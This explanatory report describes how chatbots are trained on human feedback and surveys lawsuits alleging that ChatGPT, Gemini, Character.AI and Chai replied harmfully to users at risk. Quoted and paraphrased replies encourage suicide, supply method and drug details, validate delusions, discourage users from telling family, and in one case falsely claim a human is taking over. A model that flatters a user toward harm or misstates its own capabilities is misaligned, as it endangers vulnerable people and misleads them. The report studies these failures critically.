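# Harmful and Self-Harm-Encouraging Replies from Chatbots Trained on Human Feedback: Documented Cases and Proposed Explanations

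## How is a chatbot trained on human preferences?

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude is built on a large language model, a program that produces text a small piece at a time. The developer trains this model further to hold a conversation, and much of that training relies on human judgement. People read alternative replies and pick the one they think is better, and the developer adjusts the model to give replies like the preferred ones more often. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

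Some chatbots trained on human preferences have given replies that encouraged suicide, helped users plan self-harm, fed delusions or offered dangerous medical and drug advice. One explanation is that the method itself is at fault, because reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards what people approve of, and approval is only a proxy (a measurable stand-in) for the user's wellbeing. Other explanations attribute the replies to the text the model first learned from, or to safeguards that weaken as a conversation goes on. These safeguards are trained behaviours and separate systems meant to stop or redirect a dangerous conversation. To judge between the explanations, a reader needs to know roughly how the training works and where in it a company can act to improve safety.

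A chatbot's reply can be harmful in several ways, which may have different causes. Encouragement presents suicide or self-harm as good or reasonable. Practical assistance gives a person information or help for a dangerous act, and its tone can be neutral. Validation of a dangerous belief confirms something false that puts the user at risk, such as the idea that a necessary medicine is poison. Failure to redirect means continuing with the task or story after the user has signalled danger, without steering them toward help, even though the reply may contain nothing objectionable.

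Company policies only partly match this division. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) lists promoting suicide and giving instructions for dangerous activities under one heading, and medical advice that contradicts the scientific consensus under another. None of its six headings covers a reply that merely fails to redirect the user.

### Text prediction and example replies

The developer first trains the model to predict text. At each point in an enormous body of text, the model assigns probabilities to what might come next, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers so that what did come next gets a higher probability. The result, called the base model, can write fluently on almost anything, but nothing in its training has favoured being useful or careful. Given a question, it may answer or may produce more questions, because web pages contain both patterns.

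The standard historical example of the next steps is InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from its base model GPT-3. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. The contractors first wrote example replies to some 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate those replies. This stage, called supervised fine-tuning, still trains the model to predict text, but on a small set of examples of an assistant behaving as its makers want.

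### Comparisons and the reward model

Judging replies is quicker than writing good ones, so the contractors next ranked the model's own replies, four to nine at a time for the same prompt. A ranking of nine replies yields 36 pairs, each with one reply that the contractor judged better. These pairs are the preference data, and InstructGPT's covered about 33,000 prompts.

From them OpenAI trained a reward model, a second model that reads a prompt and a reply and puts out a single number. The link between that number and the human choices is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

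$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and any earlier conversation, $A$ and $B$ are two replies, and $r$ is the reward that the model gives each reply. The left-hand side is the chance that a person prefers $A$ to $B$. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any difference in reward into a number between 0 and 1. If the rewards are equal, the chance is 50%; if $A$'s reward is one point higher, it is about 73%, and if three points higher, about 95%. Training adjusts $r$ until the formula gives the highest possible probability to the choices that people made.

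The formula uses only the difference between rewards. Adding ten points to every reply's score leaves all the predictions unchanged, so there is no natural zero below which a reply counts as unacceptable. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero by convention at the average score of the contractors' own example replies. This matters for rare and dangerous conversations because, if both drafts handle a suicidal message badly, the reward model still learns to score replies like the less bad one above replies like the other.

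The judgements are also noisy. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and OpenAI had only one person judge most comparisons. The reward model correctly predicted just under 70% of the choices made by contractors whose judgements were not in its training data. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the result reflects the preferences of a particular group of paid workers following OpenAI's instructions. They also noted that the businesses whose prompts shaped the data might not have had their end users' wellbeing in mind, and gave the example of a customer who wants people to spend as long as possible on a platform.

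### Reinforcement learning, and the penalty that restrains it

In the last stage, the model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely. Nobody needs to read these replies. For InstructGPT, OpenAI used about 31,000 customer prompts with no human labels. In each round of training, the model received one prompt, wrote one reply and got one score, so the score doesn't reflect how the user is doing twenty messages later.

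Left to itself, such training would find replies that the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore add a penalty for moving far from the starting model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the whole objective as

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

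The symbol $\pi$ stands for the model in training, treated as a set of probabilities over possible replies $y$ to the prompt $x$. The first term is its expected reward, the average score of the replies it would give. The second term contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model $\pi_{\text{base}}$. The divergence is zero when the two are identical and grows as the model favours replies that the starting model would rarely have written. A larger $\beta$ gives this penalty less weight relative to the reward, which increases optimisation pressure, or how strongly training pushes the model toward high-scoring replies.

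Ouyang and colleagues multiply the penalty by $\beta$, while Shapira and colleagues divide it by $\beta$, so a large $\beta$ in the InstructGPT paper means less pressure. In this formula, "base" means the model that reinforcement learning starts from. For InstructGPT, that was the model after fine-tuning on example replies, not the raw text predictor.

In the ideal case, the objective has an exact solution, which multiplies each reply's starting probability by $e^{\beta r(x,y)}$ and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. In an invented example, the starting model responds to a certain message by validating a dangerous belief 5% of the time and redirecting the user 95% of the time, and the reward model scores validation one point higher. The share of validating replies rises to 12.5% with $\beta = 1$ and to 51% with $\beta = 3$. If the reward model instead scores redirection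 one point higher, the share falls to about 0.26% with $\beta = 3$.

The same algorithm can make a chatbot safer or more dangerous, depending on whether safe or harmful replies receive modestly higher rewards. Shapira and colleagues conclude that optimisation pressure amplifies a bias that must already exist in the learned reward. They focus on sycophancy, which means agreeing with, praising or validating the user when accuracy or good judgement calls for something else. Measurement is needed to determine how often real rewards favour sycophancy.

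A developer can also apply optimisation pressure without reinforcement learning, by having the model write several drafts, scoring them and keeping the best one. More drafts mean more pressure. Meta uses this method to build training examples for the AI characters on its social apps, and *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which it applied too much pressure. The reward model scored replies from the twelfth version of the model above those from the previous version on 70.7% of prompts drawn from user traffic, which was unusually high. On Meta's internal prompts the share was only 43.7%, and in a live test with users one of the two main engagement measures fell by 2.9%. Meta's team now treats a share above 65% on user-traffic prompts as a warning sign. The target was engagement, but a reward model that is unreliable far from its training data is also a problem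 when the target is safety.

### What OpenAI told its raters

A reward model can only be as protective as the human judgements it learns from. While contractors were producing training data for InstructGPT, OpenAI told them to treat helpfulness to the user as the most important criterion, above truthfulness and harmlessness. But for the final evaluations, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about".

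Ouyang and colleagues did not put harmlessness first in training because they would have had to decide which requests the model should refuse, and the right answer differs between applications. They also worried that the model might over-generalise and refuse innocent requests. They left the problem to later work.

Under the instructions for the final evaluations, contractors could rank a much more helpful reply first if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless the task was in a "high stakes domain" such as therapy or medical advice. Most of the conversations discussed in this report fall in those two domains. The exception applied to the grading of the finished model, but not to the rankings that produced the reward.

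The contractors gave each reply an overall score and answered a list of yes-or-no questions about it, including whether it "encourages or fails to discourage" violence, abuse, terrorism or self-harm. Because this question combines encouragement with failure to discourage, the answers cannot separate the two. Another question covered harmful advice. The published formula for training the reward model uses the rankings alone, so a yes to either question could affect the reward only if the same contractor also ranked the reply lower. Neither question is among the measures on which the team reports a difference between its models. The team explains that most of the remaining categories came up too rarely for a statistically significant comparison.

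OpenAI also tried asking contractors whether a reply was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required too much guessing about how someone would use the text. The contractors could not see the setting a prompt came from, so they could not tell, for example, whether a question about doses came from a nurse or a person in despair.

Ouyang and colleagues wrote that perhaps their greatest limitation was that, in most cases, the models follow the user's instructions even if that could lead to harm in the real world. Of the four kinds of harmful reply, this training method most clearly encourages practical assistance. The 2022 instructions do not describe current products, however, because developers have since added safety to the procedure at several points.

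### Where safety can enter

The simplest way to train a chatbot to respond well to people in crisis is to write good example replies to their messages and fine-tune on them. OpenAI screened its InstructGPT contractors partly on how well they wrote replies to sensitive prompts, but only about 1% of the prompts in this fine-tuning stage were labelled "sensitive content". Meta mixes internal safety data into the fine-tuning of its characters, then runs a short round of direct preference optimisation, which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. Nie and colleagues describe this round as a small patch for urgent fixes to safety and style.

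A company can address harm in its instructions to raters, or go further and collect separate judgements about harm. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected such judgements. In one set of conversations, crowdworkers made ordinary requests and chose the more helpful and honest of two replies at each turn. In the other, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply, which the researchers then used as the one to avoid. Reward models trained mainly on one kind of judgement did much worse than chance on the other. A reward model trained on both learned to favour helpful replies to ordinary requests and polite refusals of harmful ones. Testers could draw harmful replies far more easily from a chatbot trained for helpfulness alone than from one trained on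 both.

The same method gave quite different results with different data, which is good evidence that knowing a chatbot was "trained with RLHF" is not enough to tell whether it is safe. It is weaker evidence about users at risk. The crowdworkers mostly decided for themselves what "harmful" meant, and Anthropic had asked them to seek help with harmful goals, such as a bank robbery, or to elicit toxic language. Someone who is lonely and wants agreement is doing neither. Bai and colleagues also noted that picking the worse reply at every turn explores bad behaviour thoroughly but is probably not ideal for teaching good behaviour. Users in danger often need a better reply than a refusal.

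Companies also count needless refusals as faults, which pushes training in the opposite direction. This is partly justified, since a chatbot that backs away from every mention of sadness isn't useful. Meta's raters always had to mark "false refusals", and its automatic checks also tracked how often replies sounded preachy. A rater might have marked down a reply that interrupted a story to ask whether the user was all right, but Nie and colleagues do not report how often that happened.

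Written rules can put safety into the training data without a human judging each case. In May 2023, Anthropic published a "constitution" for its Claude models, with principles drawn from its own research, the UN Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. Nathan Lambert stresses in lecture slides on RLHF that the document is an input to training, not a description of how the finished model will behave. The pipeline that generates training data samples principles from the document.

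The last step is to add filters outside the model. Meta runs safety classifiers on both users' messages and the characters' replies, and rejects those that break its rules. Google DeepMind lists product-level safety filtering among its measures for Gemini. Such filters can work even when the reward has taught the model to behave badly. They presumably work best on encouragement and explicit instructions, which can be recognized from a single message. A reply that validates a delusion may seem kind unless the filter also considers the user's earlier messages.

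### Which products are known to use it?

OpenAI presented ChatGPT in November 2022 as a sibling of InstructGPT, trained by the same methods with small differences in data collection. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* had announced InstructGPT models as the default on its developer interface. Shapira and colleagues also cite a 2025 account in which OpenAI attributed a lapse in a model's behaviour to giving short-term preference signals too much weight. The best-known case of such a lapse is the GPT-4o update of April 2025. The mix of rewards used to train the current models is not public.

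Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro confirms that the model was trained with human-preference data and "reinforcement learning from human and critic feedback". Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), a disclosure for the European Union, also lists preference data for the Gemini 3 Pro family and adds that the company trains AI models on users' chats with the Gemini apps. Neither document explains who the raters are or what Google asks them to do.

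Meta has published the most detail, but about the characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, not about its general assistant, Meta AI. Raters rank the characters' replies by how engaging they are. Meta trains Bradley–Terry reward models on those rankings, then uses fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, much as described above. It also experimented with clicks, reactions and usage data from the public, but ended up using only two of these signals, and only to select training examples. They were whether a user continues the conversation within ten minutes and whether the user gives a thumbs-up. The stated aim of the process is engagement, and Meta handles safety through separate data, classifiers and tests before release.

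The available information on Character.AI, whose users talk to invented personalities, is limited and second-hand. Blockchain News reported in late 2025 that the company's Kaiju models are trained with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning based on user feedback, with an optional classifier that checks users' messages for safety. AI Engineer's *Conversational AI and interactive entertainment* adds that the company documented Kaiju while changing what it builds on, so the description may not fit the characters people talk to now. Chai, a smaller companion app, says in its own *Applied Research* that it uses RLHF and reward models and measures the results in engagement and revenue.

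Nie and colleagues call the development of conversational AI "largely opaque". Their paper does explain its method, but neither it nor Google's two documents give the instructions raters follow when a conversation turns to suicide, or how much safety counts relative to approval in the final reward.

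## What did chatbots say to users who were thinking of suicide?

Companies do not publish their users' conversations, so most of the known replies became public because a family found the chat logs after a death. A few families gave the logs to reporters, but more went to lawyers, so the main sources are complaints, the documents that open lawsuits. A complaint contains one side's allegations before any court has tested them, and the lawyers who write it choose which messages to quote.

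The amount of chat text available varies widely between cases. Reporters read nearly 70 pages of the final conversation in one case, while only a sentence or two is public in others.

### Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, used ChatGPT from September 2024 until his death on 11 April 2025. The model was GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May 2024. His parents sued in August 2025, and the replies below come from their amended complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI*.

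He first used ChatGPT for help with geometry and chemistry homework. By late autumn he was writing about loneliness and feeling nothing, and ChatGPT explained emotional numbness and offered to explore it with him. In December he wrote that it calmed him to know that suicide was possible. In the quoted reply, ChatGPT told him there was no shame in this and that many anxious people find solace in imagining an "escape hatch". A therapist might say something similar before asking how much danger he was in, but the quoted reply contains no questions and makes suicidal thinking sound like a way of coping.

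The parents allege that from January 2025 ChatGPT answered his questions about methods in detail, sometimes attaching crisis resources. But on 10 March, it correctly told him that he was describing suicidal ideation, the clinical term for thinking about or planning suicide, and added that the part of him that hesitated was "worth listening to". When he said he would kill himself that night, it responded to each message with what the complaint calls "gentle suggestions to reach out for help", and then continued the conversation. On 21 March, it resisted a question about a method and gave crisis resources, but answered after he said he was working on a fictional character. According to the complaint, ChatGPT had itself raised the possibility of a fictional purpose shortly before.

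The boy made several attempts over the next two weeks and told ChatGPT about them. After one, it warned him accurately that he was in serious medical danger and suggested medical attention. A few hours later, when he described a difficult talk with his mother, ChatGPT replied that it was "okay—and honestly wise" not to open up to her about this kind of pain. He then wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans where someone would find it and stop him. ChatGPT asked him not to, and offered their chat as "the first place where someone actually sees you". This exchange is probably the hardest in the complaint to defend, because the boy had proposed something that might have brought help and ChatGPT steered him away from it.

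His parents allege that in April ChatGPT discussed his plan in admiring, literary terms, told him he did not owe anyone his survival, and offered to help write a farewell letter. They say that on the last night it answered technical questions about his preparations while telling him it knew what he was asking. This case includes all four kinds of harmful reply: encouragement, practical assistance, validation of a dangerous belief, and failure to redirect.

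The complaint also says that OpenAI's own monitoring systems counted 213 mentions of suicide by Adam and 1,275 by ChatGPT. The second count may overstate the harm, because it would include replies that recommended a suicide hotline. OpenAI's system allegedly flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence, and the rate of flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December to over 20 a week in April. If these figures are right, a failure to detect the risk doesn't explain much, because OpenAI's system was detecting it while ChatGPT kept chatting.

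OpenAI responded in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards, such as pointing a user to a crisis line, can work at first but become less reliable over a long conversation, and that it was working on this. According to PolitiFact, OpenAI also objected to the messages excerpted in the lawsuit, calling them "selective portions" in a public statement.

### Zane Shamblin

Zane Shamblin was 23 and had just finished a master's degree at Texas A&M University when he died on 25 July 2025. He had used ChatGPT since October 2023, and his parents say the harmful replies came from GPT-4o. Their amended complaint, *Shamblin v. OpenAI* (2026), includes the transcript of his final conversation as an exhibit. Kuznia, Gordon and Lavandera, who were not party to the lawsuit, also reviewed nearly 70 pages of chat from Shamblin's last hours and excerpts from thousands of earlier pages for their CNN article, *You're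 not rushing. You're just ready*.

ChatGPT's early replies to Shamblin were ordinary. In November 2023 he asked how it was going, and it answered that it was a computer program without feelings. In January 2024 he mentioned that he had thought about finding a therapist, and it encouraged him to. By the end of 2024 its replies had become slangy and intimate, with nicknames and details from past conversations. His parents attribute the change to OpenAI's design decisions. Shamblin was also writing in slang by then, so some of the familiarity may have been imitation.

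On 2 June 2025 he told ChatGPT that he had thought about suicide every day for about two months. The conversation lasted almost four hours and, by his parents' count, contained two references to 988, the US suicide and crisis hotline. Kuznia and colleagues found one of them deep in a long message that otherwise praised him for his openness and said he had a right to be angry and tired.

He was avoiding his family that month, and ChatGPT repeatedly expressed approval. When he felt guilty about not contacting his mother on her birthday, it replied that he didn't owe anyone his presence. When he didn't answer a call from his father, it called this a "power move". The complaint includes affectionate texts between him and his parents, from before and during these weeks, as evidence that he had little reason to treat them as opponents. On 4 July the replies were more mixed. ChatGPT offered to help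 him write a short message so that his family would know he was alive and, as Kuznia and colleagues report, added that the message might mean something to them. The complaint quotes another reply from that day, which described his isolation as a lifeboat.

In early July, after the user wrote about giving himself permission not to exist, ChatGPT told him that it was letting a human take over, someone trained for such moments. When he asked whether it could really do that, it answered that it could not and that the message popped up automatically. A chatbot's description of its own workings is poor evidence, but his parents also allege that no such handover existed, and CNN reported that ChatGPT does not appear to offer one. A false promise of human help may well be worse for a person in crisis than no promise, because he may wait for help that isn't coming.

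The last conversation ran for more than four and a half hours. Shamblin made clear that he planned to die that night, and the replies were mostly affirmations. ChatGPT praised his farewell note and asked for updates on how close he was to the deadline he had set. When he regretted that he would miss his brother's graduation, it replied that this was not a failure, "just timing". That reply dismissed a reason he had given to stay alive, which is encouragement in the ordinary sense of the word, and it is hard to think of context that would make it harmless.

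According to Kuznia and colleagues, ChatGPT occasionally suggested that he could change his mind, and told him he would not be weak for staying. It gave him the hotline number only once, minutes before his last message, and responded to that message with more praise.

OpenAI called the case "an incredibly heartbreaking situation" and told CNN that it was reviewing the filings. It said that in early October 2025, after Shamblin's death, it had updated ChatGPT's default model to recognise distress better, de-escalate conversations and guide people toward real-world support. The company said more than 170 mental health experts had helped with the changes.

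### Characters, missions and an "AI wife"

Raine and Shamblin talked to a general-purpose assistant that had come to sound like a friend. In three other cases, the user was partly immersed in a story.

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died in February 2024. He had become attached to a Character.AI chatbot that played Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. Public accounts don't identify the version of the model behind the character. His mother sued in October 2024, alleging that he became increasingly isolated and that in his final conversations, after he had expressed suicidal thoughts, the character asked him to "come home to me as soon as possible, my love". The quotation comes from her lawsuit and press reports about it.

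Taken alone, the line is ordinary romantic fiction, but a boy who had talked about suicide could read it as an invitation to die. The model may have produced it without registering that meaning, because a system that competently continues a love story would produce the same sentence. The line clearly shows a failure to redirect him, but calling it encouragement requires a judgement about how he understood it. Character.AI has responded mainly with legal arguments. Kuznia and colleagues note its claim that the First Amendment protects its chatbots. The company has since added protections for children and teenagers.

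Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old in Florida, died on 2 October 2025. His father sued Google in March 2026. AI Law Wiki's *News Gavalas v Google Gemini Wrongful Death 2026* (2026), a secondary source, identifies the model as Gemini 2.5 Pro and says Gavalas upgraded to it in August 2025. Bloomberg's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* (2026) says he began by using Gemini for things like help with writing, and that his use became dangerous over two months. In his father's words, it ended in a "four-day descent into violent missions and coached suicide".

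According to the lawsuit, Gemini built up a story in which Gavalas was rescuing his conscious "AI wife" from captivity. O'Brien (2026) reports for the Associated Press that Gemini allegedly guided him on a mission to stage a "catastrophic accident" near Miami International Airport and destroy all witnesses. After the mission failed, Gemini allegedly presented Gavalas's death as the next step. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google sued over allegations its AI led a user to die* (2026) reproduces a Guardian report that quotes the court documents. According to these documents, when Gavalas wrote that he was terrified of dying, Gemini replied that he was not choosing to die but "choosing to arrive".

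The allegations in this case go further than those in Setzer's. Besides staying in character while a user was in danger, the chatbot allegedly supplied the false belief, set him tasks based on it and then argued against his fear. Google says that Gemini identified itself as an AI and repeatedly directed him to crisis hotlines, according to a summary by the news aggregator Particle, *Wrongful-Death Suit Says Google’s Gemini Coached Suicide and Urged ‘Mass-Casualty’ Mission*. Both accounts could be true, because a model can give a hotline number in one message and resume the story in the next. The quoted lines alone don't show how often Gemini did each.

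A Belgian man in his thirties exchanged messages for six weeks with Eliza, a chatbot on the Chai app, before his death, which became public in March 2023. His widow showed the logs to journalists. He was extremely anxious about climate change, and Eliza reportedly encouraged his belief that he could sacrifice himself in return for AI saving the planet. It also asked why he had not died sooner if he wanted to die, and told him they would live together in paradise. Chai's founder acknowledged the case and said the company was working on safety and had added supportive text beneath conversations on unsafe topics.

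### Alice Carrier and the crisis line

Alice Carrier's case is the most useful of the shorter ones for understanding why replies go wrong. She was a 24-year-old web developer in Montreal who used ChatGPT from November 2023 until her death on 2 July 2025. Her mother's complaint, *Carrier v. OpenAI* (2026), quotes replies from the whole period, including the good ones.

In March 2024 she asked how to deal with suicidal thoughts. ChatGPT advised her to talk to someone she trusted, call a helpline, consider therapy and make a safety plan. GPT-4o became her default model two months later, but the complaint concedes that replies remained appropriate through 2024. In January 2025, when she wrote about wanting to hurt herself, GPT-4o still encouraged her to seek human contact. By June it was offering its own company instead. When she told it that she was considering ways to die, it said she needed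 someone to sit with her in the darkness and asked to be that person.

Around 1 July, GPT-4o suggested a crisis line. Carrier objected that crisis lines only call the police or hang up. GPT-4o agreed, added that for people like her calling one can "feel downright dangerous", and promised not to push the idea that night. Some people do have bad experiences with crisis services, so her objection deserved a serious answer, but a useful one would have looked for another person or service she could accept. GPT-4o instead strengthened her reasons for refusing the crisis line. When she wrote that death was the only way out, it replied that in her place it would probably feel the same.

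Even then, GPT-4o's replies were mixed. It told her that it would not help her die, and on the evening of 1 July it gave her a crisis number again and told her to reach out to someone. According to the complaint, the final conversation, the next afternoon, contained no referral. GPT-4o spent it criticising her partner.

### Seven lawsuits in one day, and two later ones

Tech Justice Law Project's *Seven “AI Delusional Disorder” Cases* (2025) lists the lawsuits that the legal organisation and the Social Media Victims Law Center filed against OpenAI on 6 November 2025. Shamblin's is one of them. Three others concern men and a boy who died, and the list names GPT-4o as the product in all of them. OpenAI told CNN the same day that it was reviewing "today's filings".

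Amaurie Lacey was 17 when he died in June 2025. His family alleges that ChatGPT gave him information about a suicide method and told him it was there to help however it could.

Joshua Enneking, 26, died in August 2025. He had confided in ChatGPT about anxiety, gender identity and suicidal thoughts, and his family alleges that it later gave him practical information. According to the lawsuit, it also told him that only "imminent plans with specifics" would lead to a report to the authorities. He later described specific steps he was taking, but no report followed. In Shamblin's case, too, the chatbot had described a human response that did not happen.

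Joe Ceccanti, 48, also died in August 2025. The lawsuit over his death alleges that ChatGPT fed delusions that put him in hospital, and that he then went back to using it and stopped therapy. The lawsuit is mostly about ChatGPT validating his false beliefs over a long period.

Austin Gordon, 40, had long, emotional conversations with ChatGPT. Police found his body on 2 November 2025. His mother sued in January 2026 and calls the product "inherently dangerous". He died about a month after OpenAI says it improved its default model. The timing alone does not show that the improvement failed, because he may have been using a different model.

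The same difficulty affects the most recent case. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died on 22 April 2026. His father describes a few conversations with ChatGPT over three months, which places them in early 2026, well after OpenAI announced its changes. Tech Justice Law, which filed the seven earlier lawsuits, alleges in an October 2026 press release that ChatGPT led him "unprompted" into philosophical discussions that convinced him life was suffering and death was freedom. The organisation also says that he had no history of mental health problems and that police found no family or emotional cause.

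It is unclear which model Habib used. The release mentions GPT-4o only when describing the coordinated lawsuits that his case is likely to join, most of which concern earlier events. If he was using one of the newer models, his case would be evidence that the announced changes did not prevent this kind of conversation; otherwise, it would tell us little about them. The release gives only the plaintiffs' account and quotes none of the chatbot's replies.

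| Case | Product and model | Main kinds of reply reported | Source of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam Raine, 16 | ChatGPT, GPT-4o | All four kinds | Complaint |
| Zane Shamblin, 23 | ChatGPT, GPT-4o | Encouragement, failure to redirect | Complaint and CNN's review of the logs |
| Sewell Setzer, 14 | Character.AI, version not public | Failure to redirect, possible encouragement | Lawsuit, through the press |
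| Jonathan Gavalas, 36 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Validation of delusion, encouragement | Lawsuit, through the press |
| Belgian user, thirties | Chai, character "Eliza" | Validation of delusion, encouragement | Logs from his widow, through the press |
| Alice Carrier, 24 | ChatGPT, GPT-4o | Validation of hopelessness, failure to redirect | Complaint |
| Amaurie Lacey, 17 | ChatGPT, GPT-4o | Practical assistance | Lawsuit |
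| Joshua Enneking, 26 | ChatGPT, GPT-4o | Practical assistance, failure to redirect | Lawsuit |
| Joe Ceccanti, 48 | ChatGPT, GPT-4o | Validation of delusion | Lawsuit |
| Austin Gordon, 40 | ChatGPT | Long emotional conversations, kind of reply unclear | Lawsuit |
| Mathias Habib, 15 | ChatGPT, model not established | Validation of hopelessness | Lawyers and father |

### What recurs

In the three cases with long quotations (Raine, Shamblin and Carrier), the chatbot referred the user to help, but inconsistently. It dropped the referral when Carrier objected, then referred her again the same evening. It gave Raine sound medical advice after one suicide attempt and, hours later, advised him to keep things from his mother. Each referral was one part of a message, and later messages did not seem to depend on whether the user had acted on it.

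The good early replies, which encouraged Shamblin about therapy and gave Carrier safety advice, date from early 2024, before GPT-4o was released. The worst replies came from GPT-4o, after many months of personal conversation. Both the model and the length of the relationship had changed by then, so it is unclear from these cases how much each contributed. Carrier received acceptable replies from GPT-4o in January 2025, which suggests that the model's release alone was not enough to cause the harmful ones, though OpenAI also updated GPT-4o several times that year.

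In all three cases, the chatbot agreed with the user that nothing could improve. It treated this conclusion as an insight to be respected, although hopelessness is itself a symptom that can pass. Several replies then made death sound like an arrival or a reunion. Gemini allegedly did so with Gavalas and Eliza with the Belgian user, and ChatGPT told Shamblin that his childhood cat would be waiting for him.

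The clearest cases of a chatbot discouraging a user from telling family are Raine's and Shamblin's. In Carrier's case, the chatbot discouraged her from turning to her partner and crisis lines. This pattern fits the idea that the chatbot sides with the user in every conflict, even against people trying to keep the user alive, which would be a form of sycophancy.

Flattery explains practical help less well. Raine, Lacey and Enneking allegedly got information by asking for it, and a neutral answer needn't flatter anyone. These replies are more naturally described as following instructions too readily, which InstructGPT's developers had already listed as a limitation in 2022. An explanation based only on flattery therefore leaves out some of the most dangerous replies. In Gavalas's case, if the allegations are accurate, the chatbot also pushed against the fears he expressed to it.

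### How far do the lawyers' choices explain the pattern?

Raine's parents allege in their complaint that by April 2025 he was exchanging more than 300 chats a day with ChatGPT. The Los Angeles Times (2025) describes their first complaint as nearly 40 pages long. Because the lawyers had so much text to choose from, their selection can make occasional replies look habitual.

In the Raine complaint, the plaintiffs' lawyers quote ChatGPT's harmful answer about the fictional character at length, but they reduce its earlier refusal to a short bracketed note that it initially resisted and provided crisis resources. Readers therefore can't see how the refusal was worded. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI argues in court that the full chat history contains more than 100 referrals to crisis resources.

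The complaints also resemble one another in wording and storyline. Raine's and Shamblin's come from different law firms, yet both contain nearly the same sentence about a tragedy that was not a glitch or an unforeseen edge case. Both describe a homework tool that became a confidant and then a "suicide coach", a phrase that Tech Justice Law Project (2025) also used in the headline of its press release on the seven lawsuits. Some of the similarity between the cases therefore comes from how the lawyers described them, and the neat progression from helper to coach deserves particular caution. The order of events is sometimes uncertain too, since the Raine complaint dates the exchange about what he owed his parents to five days before his death in one paragraph and to the day before it in another.

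However, "selective portions" is an objection about missing context, and more context would do little to excuse some of the quoted messages. Shamblin's final night is the best test of this. The complaint's account leaves out the moments when ChatGPT suggested that he could stay alive, which CNN reporters found in the logs. The reporters still concluded that ChatGPT had "repeatedly encouraged" him, right up to the end. On that evidence, the lawyers made the record look more uniform than it was, but they did not invent the encouragement.

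A more basic selection happens before any lawyer is involved. These conversations became public because someone died. A user who wrote a similar message, received the 988 number and called it has no reason to sue, so his conversation stays private. The eleven cases can show that such replies occur in several companies' products, but they cannot be used to estimate how often.

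## What other dangerous replies have been documented?

Chatbots have also given dangerous replies to people who had no wish to die. Most of these people wanted advice about drugs, medicines or food, and one was doing coursework. Comparing their cases helps test the explanations, because the replies came about in different ways.

In some dangerous replies, the chatbot confirms what the user believes or hopes. In others, it carries out a request that it should have refused or questioned. Occasionally, it is hostile to a user who did nothing to provoke it. Training that rewards approval would most naturally produce agreement, and training to follow instructions would produce compliance. Neither explains hostility well, because few raters would prefer an insult, so a hostile reply suggests a cause outside the reward.

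### Drug advice after a refusal

Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old college student in California, died of an accidental overdose on 31 May 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in May 2026. According to CNA's *OpenAI faces lawsuit in California court claiming chatbot gave advice that led* (2026), their central allegation is that ChatGPT at first refused to advise him about drugs and warned him of the risks, but began to answer after OpenAI launched GPT-4o in 2024.

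The parents allege that ChatGPT used the authoritative language of a doctor, told their son which drug to take next and tailored its suggestions to the experience he wanted. It also allegedly saved details of his drug use in its memory and used them to personalise later advice. On the day he died, they say, it suggested another drug to relieve a side effect of one he had already taken. ABA Journal's *Parents accuse ChatGPT of assisting in son’s drug-induced death* adds the allegation that it did not warn him of the risk.

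ChatGPT mostly complied with Nelson's requests for information, but it also expressed some agreement. In chat records that SFGATE published before the lawsuit, it responded to one of his plans with "Hell yes".

A flat refusal might not have kept him safe, since someone who is going to take drugs anyway may be better off knowing the dangers. Some drug services give such information for that reason, but recommending the next drug goes well beyond that. In a statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*, his mother also complains that ChatGPT "did not actively encourage him to seek help".

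According to Daily Journal's *Parents sue OpenAI, claim ChatGPT encouraged drug use*, the parents allege that OpenAI knowingly weakened its safeguards to increase engagement. The change of model is a plausible reason the refusals stopped, but ChatGPT had also accumulated a record of their son's habits, and he may have learned how to phrase his questions. OpenAI could distinguish between these explanations by putting his early questions to both models, with and without the saved memories.

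OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said the conversations took place on an earlier version of ChatGPT that is no longer available. It added that ChatGPT is not a substitute for medical care and that the company has continued to strengthen its safeguards.

### Stopping a seizure medicine

Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle, had severe epilepsy. She died in February 2026 after following a ChatGPT plan to reduce her seizure medication to zero. Her parents sued OpenAI on 27 October 2026.

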